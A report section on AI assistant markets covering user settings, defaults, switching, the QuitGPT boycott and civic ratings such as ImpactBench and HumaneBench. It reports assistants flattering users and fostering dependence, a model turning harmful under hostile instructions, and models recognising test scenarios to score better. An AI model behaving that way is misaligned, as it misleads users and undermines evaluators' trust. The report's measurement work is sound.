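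Knowing an assistant's training policy predicted people's use of protective tools better than worry did. Zou counted how many of five such tools each person had used, including temporary chats and deleting history. People who knew their assistant's policy had used 0.34 more tools on average, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more. This is a correlation, and people who like adjusting settings may also be more likely to read policies. If the finding carries over to flattery, though, telling people how their assistant behaves would lead more of them to change their settings than making them more worried would.

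People also say they would pay for better terms. In Zou's survey, respondents chose between hypothetical plans, with no real payment involved. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97.

The default matters a great deal. If 19 users in 20 never open the personality menu, the company's choice of default determines how those 19 are treated, unless they ask for something else in the chat. A long menu can still help the one who does open it. It also lets the company tell critics that anyone who wanted a franker assistant could have chosen one.

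### Concierge, collaborator or coach

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a different kind of menu. Users would choose among three modes of interaction (concierge, collaborator and coach), and the model would explain its reasons whenever it pushed back. It also proposes that developers train models on long-term measures, such as whether people reach their goals and regret less, instead of momentary approval.

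The names suggest how each mode might treat the woman who wants to end a ten-year friendship. A concierge does what she asks, so it fixes the grammar in her message and hands it back. A collaborator works on the problem with her, and might ask what she hopes will happen after her friend reads the message. A coach holds her to her own goals, so if she once said that she gives up on people too quickly, it would bring that up.

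This menu is more useful to a buyer than a list of personalities because it describes a working relationship rather than a voice. She can tell from the word "coach" that she will hear things she dislikes. She may also want different modes for different parts of her life, such as a concierge for travel and a coach for her marriage. Criticism might also be easier to take if she has agreed to it. In the experiments so far, researchers assigned people to the frank assistant without asking them, and those people liked it less. An obvious thing to test is whether people who had asked for it would like it better.

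Under the proposal, companies would still have to make the hard choice of which mode to set as the default. A company that chose concierge would give most people an assistant that never objects, and one that chose coach would be accused of nagging. Collaborator is the natural compromise, but a company could simply apply that label to its existing product. The modes would therefore need published standards, such as one for how often a coach gives way when a user argues back.

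### Choosing before the conversation or during it

Defaults influence people even when a lot is at stake. Madrian and Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Among these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies and found a substantial average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though it varied widely between studies.

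A default helps people who don't get round to choosing. Someone who chooses a frank assistant on Sunday and a flattering one on Tuesday night has a different problem, for which economists have tested commitment devices, arrangements that let people restrict their own later choices. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let American smartphone users set daily time limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram, with any change to a limit taking effect only the next day. Nobody was paid to use the limits, but having the tool cut people's use of these apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

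Stricter devices work too, but fewer people want them. In the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank customers an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen, and 28% opened one. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers there a contract under which they would lose their deposit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed, but smokers who were offered the contract were still about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

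When a user switches an assistant from coaching them to doing the work for them, the assistant could wait until the next morning to apply the change. By contrast, a student can leave ChatGPT's study mode with one click, as soon as working out the answer becomes tedious. OpenAI launched the mode without a way for parents or schools to lock it on.

Users can, however, have good reasons to change their minds in the middle of a conversation. A widower who chose a coaching assistant in the spring to get him out of the house may need comfort on the anniversary of his wife's death, which he didn't plan for when he chose. Time limits on apps such as Instagram are simpler, because an hour of use is much the same on any day. A delay of a few hours before a switch takes effect, with an exception for anyone in distress, would probably do more good than harm, but the exception would be hard to apply because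 distressed and annoyed users can type very similar messages.

Users' ability to commit to limits also depends on the company that offers them. The smartphone limits came from researchers who had no stake in how long anyone scrolled. A company that earns more when people return daily has little reason to offer limits that are hard to undo, and even a company with no such interest might expect complaints from users who couldn't undo the limits they had set.

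### One main assistant and several spares

Users who can't get what they want from an assistant's settings can try another company's assistant. How common this is depends on what counts as using a second assistant.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from online technology communities in late 2025 and concluded that switching costs were negligible. The July 2026 issue of *GenAI Chatbots*, a monthly brief from the mobile app tracking firm Apptopia, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

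| | Who | What counts as using an assistant | Share using more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues | 170 engaged users in many countries | Any active use in six months | 82% |
| Zou | 1,999 American AI users | It is the main tool for at least one kind of task | 43% |
| Apptopia | Americans with chatbot apps | Opening the app five times in a month | 14% |

The strictest measure gives the lowest figure. Apptopia's figure also leaves out people who use a second assistant on a computer or through their phone's operating system. Zou's figure is probably the most relevant to choice, because a person who uses one assistant for coding and another for personal troubles has compared them in some way.

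Most people still have one favourite assistant. ChatGPT is the main one for 58% of Zou's respondents and Gemini for 25%, with Claude a distant third.

| Share of American AI users | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it | 99% | 96% | 79% |
| Used it in the past month | 86% | 77% | 34% |
| Use it as their main assistant | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Main users as a share of past month's users | 68% | 33% | 21% |

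Gemini reaches nearly as many people as ChatGPT, but fewer than half as many have it as their favourite. Claude does best where users can check the work. It is the main assistant for 33% of those who use AI for coding, close behind ChatGPT's 39%, and people use it far less for companionship. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, but users can't check advice about friendships that quickly, so a company with better advice couldn't win them that way.

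### Trust that people acquire by using a product

Zou also asked people to rank the companies they trusted. Among people who had heard of an assistant but didn't use it, 60% put Gemini in their top three, 54% put ChatGPT and 41% put Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three, and this 35-point gap between users and non-users was the largest for any assistant. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points, so about 78% of its users put it in their top three.

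Claude's users don't trust it more than ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT. Claude stands out because people who haven't used it are doubtful. Of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. People who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, and Zou notes that a single survey can't separate this from trust that grew through use. Zou works at Profound, an AI marketing company.

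A newcomer that treats its users better doesn't need a famous name, because people can come to trust a company they had doubts about. But they have to try the product first, and until they do, they can't see how well it treats them. The newcomer's share of main users is the share of people who have heard of it, times the share of those who try it, times the share of those who stay. With Claude's figures, that is 0.79 × 0.43 × 0.21, or 7%. Raising any one of the three by a quarter raises the result by a quarter, to about 9%. The newcomer could therefore spend its money on either a year of research into better advice or a television campaign, and the campaign is less risky.

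Trust that comes from use depends on what people notice while using the product, and flattery can win it too. A new company with an accurate or pleasant assistant can win trust by letting people try it. But if the assistant's main benefit is that people have more friends after two years, a short trial won't show that, and the company needs someone else to vouch for it.

### What holds people in place

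Saved memory is the most obvious reason to stay with one assistant. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history and the personalisation built on it, which don't transfer easily between providers, among the costs of switching. The other items it lists, such as credentials and links to other software, matter mostly to businesses and programmers. It concludes that these costs slow switching but don't prevent it when the difference in price and performance is large enough.

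The effect of habit is harder to see. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor, a large difference for the same product. Some of the gap may be selection, since someone who came from Claude may use ChatGPT only for odd jobs. But it also fits with people judging every assistant by the one they learned on. If so, someone who started with a flattering assistant may find an ordinary one cold.

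People become attached to a particular model as well as to a company. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online campaign to save GPT-4o, found that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about fairness and autonomy. For people who thought of GPT-4o as a companion, no rival was a substitute, and staying with OpenAI didn't protect them from losing the model.

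Some people use the assistant that comes with their device. Tech Digest's *ChatGPT growth slows as Google's Gemini accelerates* reports a Sensor Tower estimate that twice as many American Android users reached Gemini through the phone's operating system as through its app. In Zou's survey, people who mainly use Gemini report the lowest switching costs and are the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks. They seem to stay mainly because Gemini is already there. Adorno (2026), in *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude*, likewise mentions people who are satisfied with whatever AI their Samsung or Apple phone provides.

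Building an assistant into other software doesn't guarantee that people will keep using it, though. Microsoft includes Copilot throughout Windows and Office, but Apptopia estimates that the consumer app's daily users in the United States fell from 1.1 million in March 2026 to 181,000 in July, before Microsoft merged it with the business version. Only 28% of Copilot's paying users in Zou's survey pay for it themselves, and an employer's decision to keep Copilot at work doesn't make employees use it at home.

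### Taking the memory along

Moving saved memory between assistants has become easier. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, mentions that Anthropic had recently released a memory import feature for Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into her old assistant, which lists what it has stored about her, and she pastes the list into Claude. OpenAI also lets people download their whole chat history.

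This kind of transfer moves only a summary of what the old assistant recorded about a user. The summary can include the facts that she has a sister in Leeds and hates long answers, but it can't reproduce the feel of two years of conversation. It can also include the old assistant's mistakes. If a flattering assistant recorded that "her friend Dana is toxic and takes advantage of her", the new assistant will treat this as background, however frank it is. Someone who switches because she wants to be challenged might do better to transfer only practical details, such as her recipes.

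The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some help with switching. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. A separate right to portability lets her receive data in a machine-readable form and have the company send it directly to a rival where that is technically feasible. This second right covers only data that she "provided", which the EU's data protection authorities have interpreted to include records of how she used a service, but not conclusions the company drew about her. Her messages to an assistant are therefore portable, but she can't require the company to transfer a note that she "seems lonely on Sundays", although she can probably see it. A rival also doesn't have to accept the data she brings.

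The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further but covers fewer companies. It applies only to "gatekeepers", very large firms such as Google and Apple, and only to those of their services that the European Commission has formally listed. Gatekeepers must let users of those services move their data continuously and in real time, free of charge. The law allows the Commission to list virtual assistants, but its first list, in September 2023, included none. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. Such access could matter more than data portability to someone who uses whichever assistant answers when she holds down a button.

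### What choice screens have achieved

The DMA also provides for choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser, search engine or virtual assistant from a list instead of defaulting to the platform owner's product. Regulators have tried choice screens for browsers and search engines, with very uneven results.

Russia is the main example of a choice screen that worked. After a 2017 settlement with the country's competition authority, Google began showing Android users a choice of search engine and stopped requiring phone makers to install only its own. The Russian company Yandex reported that its share of searches on Android then rose from about 37% to more than half in roughly two years. Yandex was already well known, and many Russians preferred it on their computers, so the screen let people choose something familiar.

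In an American experiment, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues made Google users choose a search engine on their computers (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2025). Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers then paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who did chose to keep it after the payments stopped. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back.

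So most of these people stayed with Google because they thought Bing was worse than it was, not because switching was a nuisance, and a list of names did nothing to correct that. A choice screen for assistants would probably have the same problem. Nearly everyone in Zou's survey had heard of ChatGPT and Gemini, but fewer than half had heard of Perplexity or DeepSeek, and even fewer would know a newcomer. Users also can't learn from a logo how an assistant responds to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. A rule that gave rivals a free two-week trial as the phone's assistant might change more minds, though it would favour whichever rival was most charming during the trial.

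American courts have been more cautious. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's search case against Google barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, but declined to order choice screens.

### QuitGPT

In 2026 the QuitGPT boycott tested whether large numbers of people would leave an assistant on principle. It began as a protest against OpenAI's politics. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million each to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, and to a group that opposes AI regulation. An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, also accused ChatGPT of helping ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It credited QuitGPT's organisers with the idea that successful boycotts are "narrow and easy", a description that fits deleting one free app.

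The campaign's big moment came at the end of February. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) put the contract at $200 million. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon almost immediately after Anthropic lost the contract.

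Lee, an analyst at Sensor Tower, reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Part of the drop was due to the weekend, since Sunday's total was only 2% below the previous week's. Claude's American downloads rose by 51% on Saturday and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time on Monday. Single-day estimates are unreliable, though. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's American downloads fell on Sunday, while Similarweb, quoted in Digiday, estimates that they rose by nearly 4%.

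Apptopia's monthly estimates give a better idea of how much lasted.

| Month | Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the US |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3% |
| January 2026 | 1.5% |
| February | about 4% |
| March | 10% |
| April | 13.1% |
| May | about 17% |
| July | 16.6% |
| August | 14.4% |

Claude kept most of its gain at least until August, when Apptopia found that its daily users were 12% below their June peak and its downloads 57% below their March high. But the boycott can't explain all of the gain. Claude's share had already more than doubled in February, when Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and the Pentagon deal didn't come until the end of that month. The share rose another seven points in April and May, after the news had faded. Even if the boycott caused all of March's rise, it would account for about six of the nearly sixteen points Claude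 gained.

In surveys of randomly selected households reported by Epoch AI, a research group, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.3% in early April, which would be about 3.5 million more people. That rise is barely distinguishable from chance, and the first survey came after the boycott had begun, so the figures miss any initial jump.

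ChatGPT's losses are harder to find. Its share of American app users fell from 45.3% in January to 38.7% in March, according to Apptopia. But it had already been falling by about two points a month, from 69.1% a year earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported before the Pentagon deal. On that trend it would have lost four of the nearly seven points anyway. More people were also using AI, so ChatGPT could gain users overall while some left in protest. In Edison Research surveys cited in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*, weekly use of ChatGPT rose from 36% of American adults in February to 43% in May. By June QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. If all of them did, OpenAI lost less than 0.1% of its weekly users worldwide.

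Many people added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 66% of Claude's app users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58% in January. It inferred that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers, but the number of Claude users without ChatGPT could also have grown. If Claude's audience only doubled over those months, that number still rose from 42 to 68 for every 100 users Claude had in January. Some of them will have quit ChatGPT. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude also spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, which suggests a partial move. In the other pairs of apps Apptopia studied, people who tried a rival then spent more time in their old app.

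Leaving may not hurt the company. In a forum discussion titled *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one participant pointed out that a free user who quits saves OpenAI the cost of answering her, though investors may lose confidence if many quit. OpenAI's advertising business makes free users more valuable, so the company now has slightly more reason to keep them.

The boycott does show that switching is practical. Hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps millions, took up a different assistant within a few weeks, despite memory and habit. But they had unusually strong help. They all learned from the news on the same day what OpenAI had done, one rival had visibly done the opposite, and friends were posting about it. Users get no such help when a company makes its assistant slightly more flattering.

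People sometimes leave an assistant because of how it treats them, but they are not always looking for more candour. The reasons Adorno gives for quitting Claude in September 2026 include its lecturing, its usage limits and a new invisible watermark in its text.

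## Whether civic groups' tests and labels can inform buyers

Changes in how an assistant treats its users rarely make the news, unlike OpenAI's Pentagon deal, so some outside groups now test assistants on users' behalf. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes one of the most ambitious attempts, an "AI Nutrition Label" that grades AI models on how they behave in simulated conversations. Researchers at MIT, the University of Southern California and Berkeley launched it in October 2026.

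### How such a test works

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind the label. To decide what counts as good treatment, the researchers had an AI model turn 26 existing tests and expert proposals into a list of observable behaviors, which they then revised. Of the 809 criteria, 460 describe good behavior, such as asking guiding questions, and 349 describe bad behavior, such as using pet names. A model passes a criterion if it shows the good behavior or avoids the bad one.

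For the woman who wants to end a ten-year friendship, a useful criterion would be that the assistant doesn't take sides after hearing only her account. To give the testers situations in which an assistant might fail, a second model wrote three scenarios for each criterion, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. This makes 4,854 conversations for each of the ten models tested.

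A third model plays the user for up to six turns. It is given a character, a reason for asking, and a private goal of making the assistant fail. In the woman's case, it might start by asking for help with the wording, mention the forgotten birthday in its third message, and later demand to be told that it is right. The scenario fixes when the simulated user pushes, so every assistant faces similar pressure, but what the simulated user writes depends on the assistant's replies.

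A fourth model judges whether the behavior occurred in the conversation, without being told whether it counts as good or bad. Nineteen outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication then reviewed a sample of conversations for 18 of the criteria, and the majority of them agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases.

A complete test would also check whether users of high-scoring assistants end up better off than users of low-scoring ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues haven't checked this, and they acknowledge that they can't know the long-term consequences of the behavior they score.

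### What the models did

| Model | Did the good thing | Avoided the bad thing | Avoided the bad thing, psychological criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 23.6% |
| Average of all ten models | 68.7% | 53.1% | 44.6% |

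The ten models differed much more in how often they avoided bad behavior than in how often they did good things. The gap between the best and the worst was 39 percentage points for avoiding bad behavior and a fairly small 16 points for doing good things. A buyer can notice helpfulness for herself, so the test is most informative about bad behavior, which she would otherwise miss.

The models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations, and avoided excessive flattery in 37%. In one conversation, the simulated user complained that a sister had responded to a bad week at work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but under pressure it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

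ImpactBench includes criteria from HumaneBench, an earlier test by a company called Building Humane Technology. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest*, explains that HumaneBench scores models on eight principles:

- respecting users' attention
- giving them meaningful choices
- enhancing their abilities
- protecting their dignity and safety
- fostering healthy relationships
- putting long-term wellbeing first
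- being transparent and honest
- designing for equity and inclusion.

The testers gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. They ran each scenario once with no special instructions, once with instructions to follow the principles, and once with instructions to disregard them. With no special instructions, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria, although Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane* notes that nearly every model did poorly at respecting users' attention. When told to disregard the principles, more than two-thirds became actively harmful. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably.

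Rumage reports that these hostile instructions were meant to imitate how a user's own wording can steer a model, but they look more like something a companion app's developer might put in a system prompt. The result is therefore useful to a developer choosing a model or to a regulator, but less useful to a parent, who can't see the app's instructions and often can't tell which model it runs on.

In 2026, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used ImpactBench to test newer models against HumaneBench's criteria, and the models avoided the bad behaviors only 34% of the time. This doesn't show that models have become worse, because ImpactBench's simulated users were trying to make them fail, and scores depend heavily on how hard testers try to do that.

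### How much weight a grade can bear

Ten of the researchers' colleagues rated the pressure in a sample of the ImpactBench conversations and judged it significant or extreme in 71% of them. The pass rates therefore measure how assistants behave under pressure, not how often they misbehave in ordinary use. The rates are still relevant to people who argue with their assistants.

Random mistakes by the judge make models look more alike than they are. If the judge gets one verdict in six wrong, a model that really passes 90% of the time would score 77% (0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6) and one that passes 60% would score 57%, so a gap of 30 points would shrink to 20. Mistakes that favour particular models are a bigger problem. OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios and judged the conversations, while Anthropic's drafted the criteria and played the user. The four models that most often did the good thing also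 came from these two companies. Those models may be the best, and having a third company's model judge the same conversations would be an easy way to check.

Experts don't always agree on what good treatment looks like. Several experts judged the same conversations on four of the HumaneBench criteria, and their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More careful wording might raise these figures, but some of the disagreement is probably about values. For example, one psychologist may see warmth in a conversation where another sees the user starting to become dependent.

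The label turns the results into letter grades. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* shows the label's design, which places an overall grade above seven grades for harms avoided, such as "avoids sycophancy," and seven for benefits promoted, such as "promotes social interaction." A user who cares mainly about flattery can sensibly ignore the other grades, because the overall ranking depends on how the researchers combine the criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding bad behavior if the researchers weight every conversation equally, but fourth if they weight every underlying test equally.

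Results on a single concern are less precise, though. Claude Sonnet 5 did best at avoiding behavior that encourages emotional dependence, passing in 43 of 72 conversations, or 60%. With so few conversations, the margin of error is about 11 points in either direction, so a difference between assistants on one line of the label should influence a purchase only if it is large.

We also don't know whether using an assistant with a better grade improves people's lives. Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of relationship-seeking on people's emotional and social health, so an assistant could deserve a bad grade for claiming to have feelings even if it didn't make its average user lonelier. The grade would still help someone who dislikes that behavior, just as an ingredient list helps a vegetarian whether or not meat would make her ill.

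### Asking the users

Another approach is to ask people how an assistant affects them. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by amandango, proposes that people fill in a short questionnaire after each conversation and that a public website rank products by the answers. The questions cover how the conversation made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. Its creator would prefer to follow people for years, but chose short questionnaires because they are much easier to collect and should still track wellbeing reasonably well.

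The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. A dashboard based only on users' answers about each conversation would probably have ranked their sycophantic assistant first, despite its effect on people's satisfaction with their social lives. The woman with the unsent message might also report feeling more able to make her own choices after an assistant told her she was right.

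Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE, on which more than 20,000 people have compared models after real conversations. Age was the largest source of disagreement among them, so a single ranking can mislead older or younger buyers. Prolific can also rank new models quickly. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026, and *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reported their rankings the next day. But HUMAINE measures which assistant people prefer, and companies already have plenty of information about that.

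### Ratings for parents, union members and shoppers

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit long known for its film reviews for parents, rates AI products by risk. In 2025 it rated Meta AI and the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi "unacceptable" for under-18s, and the versions of Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". It rated ChatGPT "moderate" and Claude, which is only for adults, "minimal". Its testers use teen accounts, so they see the product a child would see, including its filters and parental controls.

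A parent can understand these ratings in a minute, and they cover whole products rather than models. They help less in choosing between products at the same level, and a rating for a typical 15-year-old may not suit a lonely one. The ratings also depend on the testers' judgment. Google objected that the Gemini assessment seemed to include features that under-18s couldn't use, but said it couldn't be sure without seeing the testers' questions.

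In 2025 the parents' groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative had adult researchers talk to Character.AI's characters for 50 hours from accounts registered to children. The researchers recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. This is strong evidence of a problem with one app, but parents can't use it to judge whether another app is better.

Unions have mostly issued principles. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the parents' group Parents RISE! signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The press release announcing it, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), presents it as the work of a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Such a broad coalition may influence legislators, but a teacher who reads the declaration won't learn which assistant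 to use. A union could go further by submitting its own criteria to ImpactBench, which accepts evidence-backed proposals from people with no technical training.

Consumer Reports, which has tested cars and appliances for American shoppers since the 1930s, works with researchers at Stanford on "loyal agents". These are assistants that act for the user, for instance by buying a washing machine or cancelling a subscription, without favouring anyone else's interests. This loyalty is easier to test than the quality of advice about friendships. A tester can ask for the best washing machine under $800 and check whether the assistant favours shops that pay its maker a commission. The test would not detect whether the assistant flatters its user.

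### The voting-answers test

Questions about how to vote have right answers, so assistants should be easier to test on them than on advice about friendships. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the testers took their questions from common Google searches and had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. On voting procedures, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

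NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit responded that it had got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection applies to many tests. A program can send thousands of questions to a model through a developer interface, whereas testing an app often means typing them in by hand. But testing this way misses what the app adds to the model. Anthropic says in an update on its election safeguards that its released models run with extra monitoring and a system prompt. ImpactBench gave its models no system prompt unless a scenario included one, so its grades describe GPT-5.6 Terra rather than ChatGPT, which adds OpenAI's instructions, the user's settings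 and memories of earlier conversations.

Testers can answer the objection by asking the same questions through several access methods and publishing the results side by side. For example, the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* ran voters' questions under three access conditions. Testing everything through the app would be too slow, but a sample of a few hundred answers would show whether the faster method gives representative results.

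The results of election tests also depend on what counts as a failure. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI, and *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes another study.

| What counted as a failure | Share of answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% | Bloomberg Government |
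| At least one factual error | nearly 36% | Bloomberg Government |
| Incomplete or outdated | nearly a third | Nix |
| Wrong or outdated on a stated fact about voting procedures | 13.9% | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner |
| Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner |

The tests covered different questions and products, so the definitions don't explain all of the variation. But a newspaper could truthfully report either that chatbots fail on election questions 90% of the time or that they might mislead one voter in 17. Flattery is harder to define than a wrong deadline, so ratings of it are likely to vary at least as much.

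### Updates and training to the test

An update can make a rating out of date overnight. If a group had tested ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, its results would have been wrong the next day, when OpenAI released a more flattering version, and roughly right again a few days later, after the company withdrew it. Automated tests can keep up if someone pays to rerun them after every update. A rating should also carry the test date and the name of the model, so that buyers can tell when it is out of date.

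Slow effects are harder to test for. A six-turn test will catch some of the failures that build up over a conversation, but not a dependence that develops over weeks. A four-week trial might catch it, but recruiting people, running the trial and analysing the results takes many months. Both the long trials of friendliness and flattery used models from 2024. Buyers can therefore get recent results about how assistants behave, but the results about the effects of that behavior will be out of date.

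One way around this is to use slow trials to find out which behaviors do harm, and fast tests to check which current models show them. If a trial established that a certain kind of flattery makes people neglect their friends, a group could test every new model for it within days. The finding might hold for years, even after the models used in the trial had been replaced.

Companies can also tailor their models to a test. In April 2025 Meta submitted a chatty version of its Llama 4 model to the voting website LMArena, where it ranked far higher than the version Meta released to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Publishing a test's criteria and conversations, as ImpactBench does, lets outsiders check the work but also gives companies material to train on.

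Training to a test isn't always bad. If a company trains its model to stop using pet names because the label penalises them, users who dislike pet names benefit. Training to a test becomes a problem when the model learns to recognise the test's scenarios and behaves differently elsewhere. Testers can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret and comparing the model's scores on the secret and published ones.

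### Who pays the raters

Some raters have ties to the companies they rate. In January 2024, Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI to produce AI guidance for families, and two years later the two worked together on a California ballot measure about children's safety. The American Federation of Teachers is setting up a training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the MIT researchers behind ImpactBench previously worked with OpenAI on the four-week trial of ChatGPT users.

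These ties don't prove that the ratings are biased. In November 2025, almost two years into its partnership with OpenAI, Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI for mental health support. But a parent comparing ChatGPT's "moderate" rating with Gemini's "high risk" should know that Common Sense Media had a partnership with OpenAI.

Political interests, as well as money, can influence a civic group's tests. The voting-answers test included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates, with no mention of equivalent questions about Republicans. This could affect which errors about candidates the testers found. It would matter less for questions about registration deadlines, which are the same for both parties.

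Certification creates a more direct conflict of interest. Building Humane Technology plans to offer a certificate that developers can earn and buyers can look for, and it has also been seeking sponsors. If developers paid for certificates, the certifier would earn more by passing more developers. Consumer Reports avoids this conflict by buying the products it tests and refusing advertisements. Groups that test chatbots could do the same, since a chatbot subscription costs much less than the cars Consumer Reports buys.

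### Whether ratings change anything

There is some evidence that ratings influence companies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Building Humane Tech reports that one software team runs HumaneBench on a product already in use. Ratings may also influence companies through legislation. Common Sense Media sponsored the strict California bill on companion chatbots that Newsom vetoed in 2025. There is no good public evidence that a rating has led many people to change assistants, although participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues avoided bad AI systems when they could see each system's accuracy.

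Restaurant hygiene grades have a longer record. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection near the entrance. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

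Later research did not support the finding that hygiene grades reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised hospital admissions before grading began. After accounting for the outbreak, they found no sign that grading had reduced illness. Customers and restaurants can therefore both respond to a grade without anyone becoming healthier. This took 16 years to discover even though hospitals record the illnesses, and a similar mistake about AI assistants would probably be harder to detect because nobody records outcomes such as lost friendships.

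Los Angeles restaurants also had to display their grades, and customers saw them when choosing where to eat. No one has to display the AI Nutrition Label, which is on a website that buyers have to know about and look up. An app store could show the label next to the download button, but Apple and Google run the main app stores, and Google would be displaying grades for assistants that compete with its own.

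## What religious groups have recommended and built

A church could recommend an AI assistant to its members without needing Apple or Google to show them a rating, and some members would install it the same day. But hardly any religious body has recommended one. Religious groups have done much more to test the assistants people already use and to build their own.

### What religious leaders advise

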